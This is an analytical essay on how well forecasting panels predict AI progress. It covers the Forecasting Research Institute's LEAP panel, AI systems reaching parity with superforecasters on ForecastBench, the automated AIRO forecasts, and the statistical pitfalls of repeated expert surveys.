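Even that conclusion is uncertain, because 38 questions give a noisy measure of skill. Questions about unlikely events are especially poor at distinguishing forecasters by skill. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and someone who gave it 3% gets 0.0009. Both scores are nearly perfect, although one forecaster thought the event three times as likely as the other did.

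Noise like this makes a real correlation look smaller. Suppose luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in people's scores and skill for the other quarter. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would then appear as 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. With 169 people, 0.15 is about the smallest correlation that counts as significant at the 5% level, so FRI would have only about an even chance of detecting it. The results are therefore compatible with a modest link between skill and belief, though they are hard to reconcile with a strong one.

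The questions also covered several subjects, and skill at predicting bioweapons may have little to do with skill at predicting AI. The four AI outcomes are too few to judge forecasters on AI alone, and they concern how fast AI improves. The experts' better record on them is some reason to prefer their views on the pace of progress, but a much weaker reason to share their fears, because someone can be right that AI will soon win mathematics competitions and wrong that it will be dangerous.

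More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts, but everyone's accuracy score would depend partly on Bostrom's opinion.

Murphy and colleagues plan to look for the same link in LEAP. If its best and worst forecasters expect the same things for 2040, policymakers won't be able to use their records to choose between competing forecasts for that year.

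### What LEAP does differently

In LEAP, unlike in the tournament, FRI expects panelists to answer nearly every question, which makes their scores easier to compare. When people choose their own questions, a good score may only mean that they chose easy ones.

Panelists also forecast individually, without teams or debate, so nobody can earn a good record through a teammate's skill. Dropping the debate also saves a lot of time, and it had changed few minds in the tournament.

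Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a post from July 2026, cites randomised trials in which teams of forecasters consistently did better than individuals. LEAP may therefore underestimate how accurate its superforecasters could be, since they usually discuss questions and revise their answers. Having forecasters answer individually is sensible for measuring what each person believes, but it would be a poor choice if the aim were simply to get the best possible forecast.

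### LEAP's own record so far

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) doesn't appear to have published accuracy scores across LEAP's questions yet. Its post on the fourth wave makes one early comparison. The best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, had already reached the median expert's forecast for 2030. FRI connects this with the tournament, where both groups had also underestimated AI's test scores.

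Once FRI does publish scores, a link between accuracy and long-range beliefs may appear that has little to do with skill. Here are three invented panelists' central forecasts for FrontierMath:

| | End of 2025 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Panelist A | 25% | 65% |
| Panelist B | 31% | 75% |
| Panelist C | 38% | 88% |

The result for 2025 was about 41%, so C was the most accurate and also expects the most progress by 2030. If the result had been 22%, A would have been the most accurate, and accuracy would have been associated with low expectations. Accuracy is linked to expectations in both cases because people who give a high forecast for one date usually give a high forecast for the next, so a single surprising result determines whether the high or low forecasters look skilled.

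More questions won't help much if they all depend on the pace of AI progress. FRI could instead rank panelists by how accurately they forecast test scores and see what the most accurate ones expect for something less directly tied to AI progress, such as jobs. It would be better to check whether the people who did well on the 2025 and 2026 questions also do well on the 2027 ones. That would show whether skill lasts, which the tournament's comparison of accuracy with beliefs couldn't do. But it would cover only a year or two, much less than the 13 years between 2027 and 2040.

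### When will AI overtake the superforecasters?

AI systems are building up forecasting records too. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that regularly gives them new questions about future events. Superforecasters answered one set of its questions in 2024, and their median forecast became the human standard. In LEAP's fifth wave, FRI asked panelists when an AI system would beat that standard. The median superforecaster's answer was 2028, the median expert's 2030 and the median member of the public's 2033.

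AI systems answer different questions than the superforecasters did, so FRI adjusts the scores for difficulty. Suppose the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.10 on questions where a simple method scored 0.20, and an AI system has 0.08 on newer questions where the same method scores 0.15. The AI system has the lower, and therefore better, raw score, but the superforecasters beat the simple method by more. These figures are invented, and FRI's adjustment is more elaborate. The comparison gets less reliable as the human forecasts get older.

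When the panel answered, AI still forecast less accurately than the best human forecasters. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters had a modest lead over GPT-4.5, the best model they had tested.

Good Judgment complained that FRI's summary called superforecasters "bullish". It sells their forecasts to governments and businesses, so it stands to lose sales if customers decide that AI is just as good. But the details it wanted in the summary came from FRI's own report, and they change what the 2028 forecast means. Many panelists thought AI did better on the test's data-heavy questions than on geopolitics, where data are scarce.

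One respondent also pointed out that FRI tests several systems every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the standard by chance. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Another superforecaster, by contrast, expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard". An early median can therefore reflect both confidence in AI and a low opinion of the test, and the date alone doesn't show which mattered more.

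FRI doesn't seem to have answered the complaint directly, but its next major announcement about the test included the main caveats in the post itself.

### Probable parity

That announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, came in July 2026, only five months after the fifth wave's report. The best system was from Cassi AI, a forecasting company. If that system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still do at least this badly against them by chance about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

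FRI calls all of these "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. That is reasonable for Cassi but generous to the others, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. With more resolved questions, xAI and Google DeepMind might turn out to be slightly behind.

The test has two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and AI systems matched the superforecasters on these in May. Market questions come from prediction platforms and tend to require more judgement. Earlier in the year, according to Good Judgment, the superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate on market questions than the nearest AI system, but in July Cassi's system ranked above them on these too.

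Good Judgment replied within weeks that the human standard was two years old and came from people who had worked largely alone. It also objected that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, were really questions about data. Its most serious objection was that AI systems could be copying the market's price, which they can see when they answer. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

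Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested this point on ForecastBench's results up to 11 August. Of the forecasters with enough resolved market questions, 442 had scored worse than the market price they were given. None had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. Most systems would therefore have scored better by copying the price. But the superforecasters' median hadn't reliably beaten the market either, so copying can't explain away the parity between them and Cassi. These results suggest that the market questions are a poor test of any forecaster's judgement.

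Contests in which humans and AI answer the same questions at the same time avoid the problem of the old human standard. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The humans won by 0.26 points a question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. Four of the humans still ranked above every individual AI system. These results agree well with FRI's, and much of Good Judgment's criticism doesn't apply to the contest.

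All three of LEAP's median forecasts now look too late. The superforecasters' median was the closest, which reverses the pattern in the tournament, where they were the most doubtful about AI. They may have done better because the subject was their own profession.

Despite the reported parity, superforecasters still ranked first overall in the table attached to FRI's announcement, which *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces. A median forecast of 2028 also implies an even chance of an earlier AI win, so a win in 2026 wouldn't prove the superforecasters wrong. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. If that round raises or lowers the human standard, FRI will have to decide whether the panel's forecasts were about the old standard or the new one.

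### Can AI replace the panel?

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts made entirely by AI. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the unweighted median of four leading models' answers. Each model searches the web, reads sources and gives a probability with a short rationale. The first four models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

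The table compares AIRO's forecasts from 10 September with the median forecasts of LEAP's experts, who answered similar questions in May and June. A catastrophe here is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

| Event | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
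| Any catastrophe, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Any catastrophe, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The four models' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%. Because that median is the average of the middle two estimates, three of the models must have given at least about 4.5%, so the difference from the experts doesn't come from one unusual model. It could come from the wording, events over the summer or the models themselves.

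AIRO has some clear advantages over a human panel. It runs every week, while a single LEAP wave can stay open for a month, and it can answer hundreds of questions without fatigue. FRI could use AIRO to follow a forecast between waves, or to find questions worth paying people to answer again.

LEAP measures what experts believe, which a forecaster's record can't show. An official who wants to know whether economists and AI company staff disagree has to ask them. LEAP's questions about how many panelists will call AI progress "rapid" also depend on the panelists' own votes, which a model can only predict.

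Four models are also a narrow panel. The first four all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may share errors from similar training, and both companies have an interest in how dangerous AI looks. The models could also find LEAP's published forecasts when they search the web. If they did, agreement between AIRO and the experts would be weak evidence that either is right.

AIRO's membership will change too, because FRI picks the models with the highest scores on a general index of AI ability. If the forecast for 2050 rose from 6% to 8% after a new model joined, the new model might have caused the rise, rather than any new danger. LEAP repeats questions to the same people to reduce this problem. FRI publishes each model's forecasts separately, so readers can at least follow one model as long as it stays in the group.

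A good score on ForecastBench is also limited evidence that an AI system can forecast catastrophes in 2050. Like the tournament's superforecasters, the AI systems have a record on questions that resolve soon, but not on questions that take decades to resolve. Cassi's system, which matched superforecasters, isn't one of the four models in AIRO, so its result doesn't necessarily apply to them.

AIRO's conditional forecasts need particular caution. The forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 under the assumption that AI would improve faster over the next six months than each model had predicted. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when FRI tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on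 conditional questions. FRI is now testing this skill with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed.

Alexander adds that AI forecasters, like human ones, have kept underestimating AI progress, although some researchers don't think this is a special weakness. If it is, replacing LEAP's experts with AI wouldn't remove their most common error so far. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) seems to accept a limited role for its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), which describes automated forecasting as a "supplement to human elicitation". FRI also ran its tenth LEAP wave only two months before AIRO's launch.

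## What repeated answers from the same people can show

Many of LEAP's questions won't resolve until 2030 or later, but the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) can learn something sooner by repeating them. Earlier surveys of AI researchers show how hard it is to interpret a change in the answers unless the same people respond each time.

### Three surveys and a moving date

In May and June 2016, researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and several colleagues surveyed AI experts. They published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2022 and 2023 with almost the same questions. In one question, the researchers asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They drew a new sample of recently published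 authors for each survey, a design called a repeated cross-section.

| Survey | Respondents | Where they had published | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Two conferences (NeurIPS and ICML) | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | The same two | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Those two and four others | 2047 |

The dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which combined the respondents' individual forecasts. The combined forecast hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months between the last two surveys.

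ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, so many researchers may well have changed their minds. But most of the 2023 respondents hadn't taken part in 2022, and they were drawn from more publication venues. Grace and colleagues looked separately at researchers from the original two conferences and found very similar opinions, so the wider invitation doesn't seem to explain the 13-year shift. Geography doesn't seem to explain it either. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave dates about 11 years earlier than the rest, so the shift would be too large to explain even if the 2022 sample had included none of them and the 2023 sample had included only them.

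Over the longer period, the people in the field changed. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so about half had entered it after the 2016 survey and had no earlier opinion from inside the field to revise.

The surveys also don't show whether the same people revised both their short-range and long-range views. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. A few respondents might have changed their whole outlook, or many might have changed only their view of the distant future.

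Question wording matters at least as much as sampling. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every task and others when machines could take over every occupation. The two events sound nearly the same, but the 50% date was 69 years later for occupations (2116) than for tasks (2047). They also asked half the respondents for the chance of machine intelligence within a given number of years, and the other half for the number of years until that chance reached a given level. The 50% point was 34 years away with the first wording and 17 with the second.

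The analysis can also change the forecast date. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that researchers have to make judgement calls both when they fit a curve to each person's answers and when they combine the curves. AI Impacts first reported 2059 for the 2022 survey, then 2060 after changing its code and data cleaning.

Newer surveys don't yet settle much. AI Impacts' *FAQ* from October 2025 mentions a fourth survey, run in 2024, whose results were still to come. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still quoted the forecast of 2047. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a more recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced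 systems. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic. Opinion may have shifted a long way, but the two surveys asked different people different questions.

### The 49 people who answered twice

For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) wrote in 2019 to all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey. Only 84 replied, and 49 gave usable answers that the researchers could match to the earlier ones. Those 49 people's combined date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076.

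Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample of conference authors, whose forecast date was 2060. The same method gives 2058 for the whole 2016 sample. (AI Impacts' method gives 2061 for the same 2016 answers.) The forecast date of the people who answered twice moved 14 years later, but anyone who saw only the two separate samples would have concluded that opinion was stable.

Either result could be misleading. The 14-year shift wasn't statistically significant, because the group had only 49 people and their answers varied widely. But the new sample answered an easier question, about machines that beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. If researchers had become more doubtful, the easier target could have hidden the change by moving the predicted date earlier again.

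Forecasts can sometimes be compared even when the wording of a question changes. The 2016 survey asked when various milestones would be feasible, while Zhang and colleagues asked when someone would achieve them and make the result public. The second standard is stricter, so it should have produced later dates. Yet the forecasts for 13 of 18 milestones moved earlier, by about 25 years for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller, so the new wording can't explain the shift.

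For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts again contacted people from both earlier studies and gave them the questions they had answered before, instead of a new random selection. This mattered because a respondent who switched between the two versions of the date question could easily have given a date a decade or more away from their earlier one without changing their mind.

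### Changes that cancel out

A published median can also stay still while the people behind it move a lot. Here are five invented panelists who give the chance of the same event a year apart:

| Panelist | First answer | Second answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | +10 |
| B | 20% | 45% | +25 |
| C | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| D | 40% | 15% | −25 |
| E | 50% | 40% | −10 |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 0 |

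The mean is also 30% both times, but four of the five experts changed their answers, by 17.5 points on average, and B and D swapped sides. Someone who surveyed different people each time would see no difference and might conclude that the experts had settled on a view. FRI could read B's and D's rationales from both years to find out whether they had drawn opposite conclusions from the same news.

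The median can also rise when only one person changes their forecast. If C alone had changed, from 30% to 39%, the median would have risen by nine points and the mean by less than two. A headline saying that experts had raised their forecasts would then describe one person's change. For LEAP's first repeated question, the Forecasting Research Institute therefore reported how many people had raised their forecasts and how many had lowered them, as well as the averages.

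Changes in one panelist's answers also need some caution, because people rarely give exactly the same number twice. If each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of five points, the difference between two answers will have a standard deviation of about seven points, even if the panelist's belief hasn't changed. A panelist whose first answer was high by chance will probably give a lower one next time, which could be mistaken for a move towards moderation. FRI could measure this noise by asking some panelists the same question again after a week or two, before much has happened.

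### How much precision a panel adds

Asking the same people again makes it easier to detect a change in the average. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically is from the true value because of chance in who is sampled. If *n* people answer each time and their answers have a standard deviation of *σ*, the standard error of a change in the mean is:

- *σ* × √(2 ÷ *n*) with separate samples
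- *σ* × √(2 × (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *n*) with a panel

Here *ρ* is the correlation between people's first and second answers. Someone who gives a high forecast the first time usually gives a high one the second time too. Subtracting each person's first answer from their second removes most of that personal tendency. If the two surveys sampled different people, the personal tendencies in both samples would add noise to the estimated change.

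With 250 people in each survey, a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.7 between panel members' answers in the two surveys, the standard error of the change in the average is about 1.8 points for separate samples and 1.0 for a panel. If the true average rose by three points, the panel would have an 86% chance of showing a significant change at the 5% level, compared with 39% for separate samples. Separate samples would need about 833 people each to be as precise as the panel.

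This also means a panel can lose many members and still measure change well. A panel of 75 people would be as precise as two fresh samples of 250, as long as the 75 were typical of the rest.

The advantage depends on the correlation, though. In the five-person example it is only 0.12, so the panel would measure the change in the mean barely more precisely than separate samples would. The advantage is smallest when people's answers move in many different directions, although that is when the individual answers are most interesting.

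A panel estimates average opinion over the two rounds less precisely than separate samples do, because it includes 250 people instead of 500. With the same figures, the standard error of that average is 1.2 points for the panel and 0.9 for the separate samples.

The formulas apply to unweighted means, but most of LEAP's headline figures are weighted medians. FRI can estimate the error in a change in the weighted median by bootstrapping. It would draw panelists at random from its own data, allowing repeats, keep each person's two answers together, and recalculate the change thousands of times.

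### Revisions that nobody should be able to predict

Repeated answers can also show how well people respond to evidence, sometimes years before a question resolves. A rational forecaster's revisions shouldn't be predictable from what they already knew.

A panelist might give a 40% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2030, with an important test result due next month. A good result would raise their forecast to 60%, and a bad one would lower it to 20%. If they think the two results are equally likely, the average of their future forecasts is 40%, which matches their current one. But if they think a good result has an 80% chance, the average is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%, or 52%. They already expect their forecast to rise, so they should say 52% now.

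Once FRI has asked a question three times, it can test whether panelists react too little or too much to news. If panelists who raised their forecasts the first time tend to raise them again, they probably reacted too little to the first news. If they tend to lower them, they may have overreacted, or the first change may have been random error. With only two answers, FRI can still check whether revisions depend on something panelists knew at the start, such as how far their forecasts were from the panel's published median.

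A forecast that AI will do something by a deadline should usually fall a little each month that AI hasn't done it, and jump to 100% when it does. These changes balance out on average. If FRI stopped counting questions once they had resolved as yes, it would leave out the jumps, and even perfect forecasters would seem to lower their forecasts predictably.

Another problem is that the rule does not apply to medians. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 60% chance that a figure will turn out to be 10 and a 40% chance that it will be 100. Their median is 10. When they learn the answer, the median will either stay at 10 or rise to 100, so the average revision is +36 even though the panelist has done nothing wrong. The rule does apply to their mean, which is 46, and to their probability for any fixed outcome. For quantile questions, FRI should therefore test a probability, such as the chance that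 a score will be above 50%, which it can read from the curve it fits to each person's answers.

The most serious difficulty is that all the panelists see the same news. If 250 people raise their forecasts after a surprising new model, their revisions are closer to one piece of evidence about their reasoning than to 250. Todd found in October 2026 that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected too little progress over the previous 18 months. Their forecasts probably rose several times in that period, but rational people can also be surprised repeatedly in the same direction. The evidence of irrational forecasting would be stronger if the upward revisions continued for years, or if the people who revised least one year had to raise their forecasts most the next.

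### Movement should reduce uncertainty

Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a related test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure the uncertainty in a probability *p* as *p* × (1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in the forecast and adding up the squares. For a rational forecaster, total movement should equal the fall in uncertainty on average.

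This follows from the rule about predictable revisions. If the average future forecast equals the current one, the average squared future forecast equals the square of the current forecast plus the average squared change. Uncertainty is *p* − *p*², so it must fall, on average, by the average squared change.

The test can detect two opposite faults, as these invented forecasts show:

| Sequence of forecasts | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
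|---|---|---|
| 50%, 70%, 50%, 70%, 50% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 100% | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The first forecaster changes their mind repeatedly without becoming more certain, which suggests overreaction or random answers. The second moves steadily to certainty in small steps, which suggests they could have moved faster. Neither sequence is proof on its own, because the equality holds only on average. FRI would need many questions and would have to ask about the same event and deadline each time. If it asked about "the next five years" every year, the answer would change even if nobody learned anything, because the question would cover a different period.

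### What economists learned from an older panel

The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected predictions from US economic forecasters every quarter since 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990. The forecasters answer anonymously, but each has an identification number, so researchers can follow each person's answers over time. Because the survey covers the current quarter and the next four, forecasters can revise a prediction several times before the result comes out.

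In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015), Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko found that after the average inflation forecast rose, inflation tended to exceed even the new forecast, so the average had moved too little. But Pedro Bordalo and colleagues followed individual forecasters in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020) and found that, for most economic variables, people who raised their forecasts tended to raise them too much.

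The average forecast can move too little even when each forecaster overreacts to their own evidence. Suppose everyone starts by expecting 2% inflation, and the true figure will be 4%. Each forecaster has private evidence that is right on average but noisy, so it may point to 3% for one person and 5% for another. If the rational response is to move halfway towards this evidence, and everyone does so, the average forecast will rise to 3%. It will probably rise again as more evidence arrives, although nobody has made a mistake. If the forecasters move 70% of the way instead, the average will be 3.4%, which is still too low, even though each of them has trusted their own evidence too much.

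So if LEAP's median forecast rises two years in a row, that won't prove that its experts were slow to accept the evidence. FRI has the individual answers it needs to check this, but a LEAP question repeated once a year until mid-2028 will give only two or three revisions per person. By comparison, the economists' survey has more than 50 years of quarterly data.

### When panelists leave

A panel's advantages depend on the same people coming back. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first two waves and by another 4% between the second and third. (A 23% drop to the 277 experts in LEAP's second wave implies about 360 in the first, but only 339 completed any of the first three waves, so FRI may have counted in two ways.) If LEAP kept losing 4% a wave after the initial 23% drop, the 36th wave would have about 19% as many experts as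 the first.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and eighth waves. At most 399 people could have completed the first wave, so at least 66% of those who did also completed the eighth. That is far higher than the 24% who replied to Zhang and colleagues after three years.

When people drop out of the panel, the group's answers can shift even if nobody has changed their mind. FRI can avoid this by comparing only the people who answered both times, as it did for its first repeated question.

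That comparison can still understate a shift. Suppose 100 panelists all say 30%, and a year later 40 of them have moved to 60%. The average for all 100 has risen by 12 points. But if 20 of those 40 have taken jobs at AI companies that don't let them answer surveys, the remaining 80 average 37.5%, a rise of only 7.5 points.

FRI has earlier forecasts from the people who left the panel, which it wouldn't have for people who ignored a one-off survey. It can check whether those forecasts were unusual and, if so, give more weight to similar people who stayed. This wouldn't help in the example, because everyone began with the same answer.

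Dropout also differs between professions. Between the second and third waves, completions fell by 1.7% for economists and 7.2% for policy researchers. Because FRI gives each profession the same total weight, this doesn't give economists more influence overall, but it does give more weight to each policy researcher who stays, including any with unusual views.

FRI tries to keep panelists mainly by paying them for every survey they finish. It could also easily add a short question about how satisfied they were with each survey, to help spot people who might drop out. Kolenikov, Dutwin and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Predicting Future Participation in AmeriSpeak Panel*, a study of a large US survey panel, that dissatisfied members may be more likely to take part less often or leave.

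### When answering changes the answers

Taking part in a panel can change people's opinions, an effect called panel conditioning. LEAP could have a lot of it because every month panelists read background material on AI, practise turning their views into numbers and explain their reasoning. Murphy and colleagues also plan to let panelists compare their forecasts with other people's, see how accurate they were and adjust.

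This is good for accuracy but bad for measuring what experts in general believe. If panelists raise their forecasts after learning from their results that they have underestimated AI, they have really changed their minds, but their colleagues who aren't on the panel may not have. The effect could be even larger for the public sample, since few other Americans spend half an hour a month studying AI statistics.

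Conditioning can also hide a change in views, because panelists who remember their earlier answer may repeat it to seem consistent or to save time. LEAP's yearly interval should help, since panelists will have answered 50 or more other questions by the time one returns.

The surest check is to ask newcomers the same question at the same time. FRI could randomly choose some willing experts to start a year late. If their answers matched those of the experienced panelists, conditioning would be a small problem. AI Impacts has some rough evidence of this kind. It accepts that some respondents probably remembered its earlier surveys. In 2023 it invited authors from four more venues, which reduced the share of such respondents, and the answers about the risk of human extinction were similar.

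### When the list of experts ages

Even if every panelist stayed and none learned anything from taking part, the panel would slowly become less representative of the field. FRI drew up its lists for a survey that began in June 2025. By 2028, some of the most important researchers may be people who were still students in June 2025 and who work at companies founded since then.

A fixed panel misses people who enter the field after it is recruited, whom a repeated cross-section would pick up automatically. If these newcomers made up 30% of the field by 2028 and their forecasts averaged 20 points higher than everyone else's, they would raise the field's average by six points without changing the panel's.

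Changes in panelists' views as they age can also look like responses to news. A doctoral student who joined in 2025 may be working for an AI company three years later and see the technology differently because of the job. This problem could especially affect FRI's results by profession, since a panelist who changes jobs could move from one group to another. Keeping everyone in their original group when measuring change would prevent that.

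FRI weights the panel to match its initial lists, which is a sensible way to follow the experts of 2025 but can't show what the experts of 2028 think. Weighting by age will also become awkward. If FRI updates panelists' ages but keeps the original average of 40 as its target, the youngest panelists will count for more each year. If it keeps their original ages, the weights will be based on outdated ages.

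FRI could rebuild its lists in 2027 with the same rules and ask the people on them the same questions as the old panel in the same wave. If people on both the original and new lists who had never taken part gave answers close to the panel's, while newly listed experts gave much higher ones, the age of the original list would be the most likely explanation for the difference.

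## The first repeated question: AI's impact by 2040

In summer 2025, FRI asked panelists how large AI's impact on society would be by the end of 2040, compared with the impact of past technologies. It asked again in the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and published the results on 2 June. The experts and superforecasters expected a somewhat larger impact the second time. Because 264 of them answered both times, FRI can tell that the increase wasn't just due to a change in who replied.

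### A Richter scale for technology

Panelists answered on a scale from *On the Edge* (2024), a book by the statistician Nate Silver. Like the Richter scale for earthquakes, it is roughly logarithmic, so each level stands for a much larger and rarer impact than the level below. Murphy and colleagues print the six levels that FRI used:

| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month: a commercial success that matters in its own category | A leading brand of windscreen wipers |
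| 6 | Technology of the year: disrupts its field, with some effects beyond it | The video recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade: measurably affects daily life | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century: disrupts society broadly | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium: alters the course of human history | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event: alters the fate of the planet | The rise of humans |

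Each panelist gave a probability for every level, and FRI can turn these into an average level for each person. For example, someone who gives 20% to level 7, 50% to level 8 and 30% to level 9 has an average of 8.1.

FRI told panelists in 2025 that it would never resolve the question, because the answer is "inherently subjective", so the question doesn't affect anyone's accuracy score. FRI instead offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful rationales, which reward panelists for explaining a number well but not for getting it right. Repeating the question therefore shows how panelists' expectations change, but not whether they become more accurate. If a panelist's average rises from 7 to 9, no outcome in 2040 will settle whether they learned something important or got carried away by the news.

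In 2025, panelists disagreed even about the level AI had reached. Many panelists with low forecasts put it at about level 5 or 6, and one described current AI as "an extension of the Internet". Some with high forecasts thought it had already reached level 8 in advanced economies, because it was affecting geopolitics, energy planning and education.

This makes a single round of answers hard to interpret. Someone who thinks AI is at level 5 and will climb two levels gives the same forecast as someone who thinks it is at level 7 and will stay there. Asking the same people twice removes much of the problem, since a panelist who reads the levels strictly one year will probably read them strictly the next. But a panelist's reading of the scale can also change, since they may see chatbots as less disruptive once chatbots become ordinary. FRI could check for this by also asking which level AI has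 reached today.

FRI's phrase "net impact" is also ambiguous. A panelist who expects AI to do enormous good and enormous harm could choose level 9 because the total effect is large, or a low level because the good and harm cancel out. The examples favour the first reading, since they include the Industrial Revolution, which did much good and much harm.

On that reading, a higher level doesn't mean a better future. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about that separately in the eighth wave, and 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI's impact on the US over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive. Even so, 68.4% of experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

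### How far the answers moved

Murphy and colleagues report 2025 averages of 32% for experts and 22% for the public for level 9 or above. In a summary of LEAP's early results, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives averages of 63% and 43% for level 8 or above. The table combines these with the 2026 figures.

| Group and date | Level 7 or below | Level 8 | Level 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2025 | 37% | 31% | 32% |
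| Experts, 2026 | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 34.5% | 34% | 31.5% |
| Public, 2025 | 57% | 21% | 22% |

In 2026, the experts gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, for a total of 35% for the top two levels. The superforecasters gave 23% and 8.5%. In 2025, the superforecasters' forecasts were between the experts' and the public's. For the public in 2026, FRI's post gives an average level but no percentages.

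Among the experts, level 8 seems to have gained more probability (four points) than the two levels above it combined (three points), although FRI's post emphasises a shift towards a "technology of the millennium".

These percentages may partly reflect a change in membership, because the 2025 figures cover everyone who answered then. The average levels are better evidence of changed minds, because FRI calculated them for the experts and superforecasters who completed both surveys:

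| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and finished almost exactly where the experts had started. The gap between the two groups halved, and the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled. It isn't clear that the public's two figures come from the same people, since FRI reports them in a sentence about the 264 experts and superforecasters.

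FRI also reports that about 15% of the 264 (roughly 40 people) moved up by more than one level, while 11% (roughly 29) moved down by more than one. The other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer.

On their own, the large moves are weak evidence of a general rise. If each of those 69 people had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would happen more than a fifth of the time. The large moves also can't easily account for the whole increase. If each had been 1.5 levels, up or down, together they would have raised the overall average by only 0.06, but the actual rise across both groups was between 0.20 and 0.24. Most of the rise must have come from smaller changes, unless the large moves upwards were much bigger than the large moves downwards.

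The experts' average rise of 0.20 levels is unlikely to be chance. FRI doesn't publish a margin of error, but the share of people who moved by more than one level allows a rough estimate. If the changes followed a bell curve, their standard deviation was a little under 0.9 levels. At least 204 of the 264 people must be experts, because the panel has only 60 superforecasters, so the standard error of the experts' average change would be about 0.06, less than a third of the rise.

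The 74% figure could include panelists whose views changed substantially, because one level is a wide band on this scale. A panelist whose average rose from 7.2 to 8.1 would count as unchanged, despite going from expecting AI to have an impact like that of social media to expecting one like that of electricity. A band of a quarter of a level would show much better how many panelists kept their views.

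### Which levels gained?

FRI also compared the level each person thought most likely, and the change looks much larger by this measure. The share of matched experts who chose level 8 rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters moved from level 7 in 2025, chosen by 38%, to level 8 in 2026, chosen by 43%.

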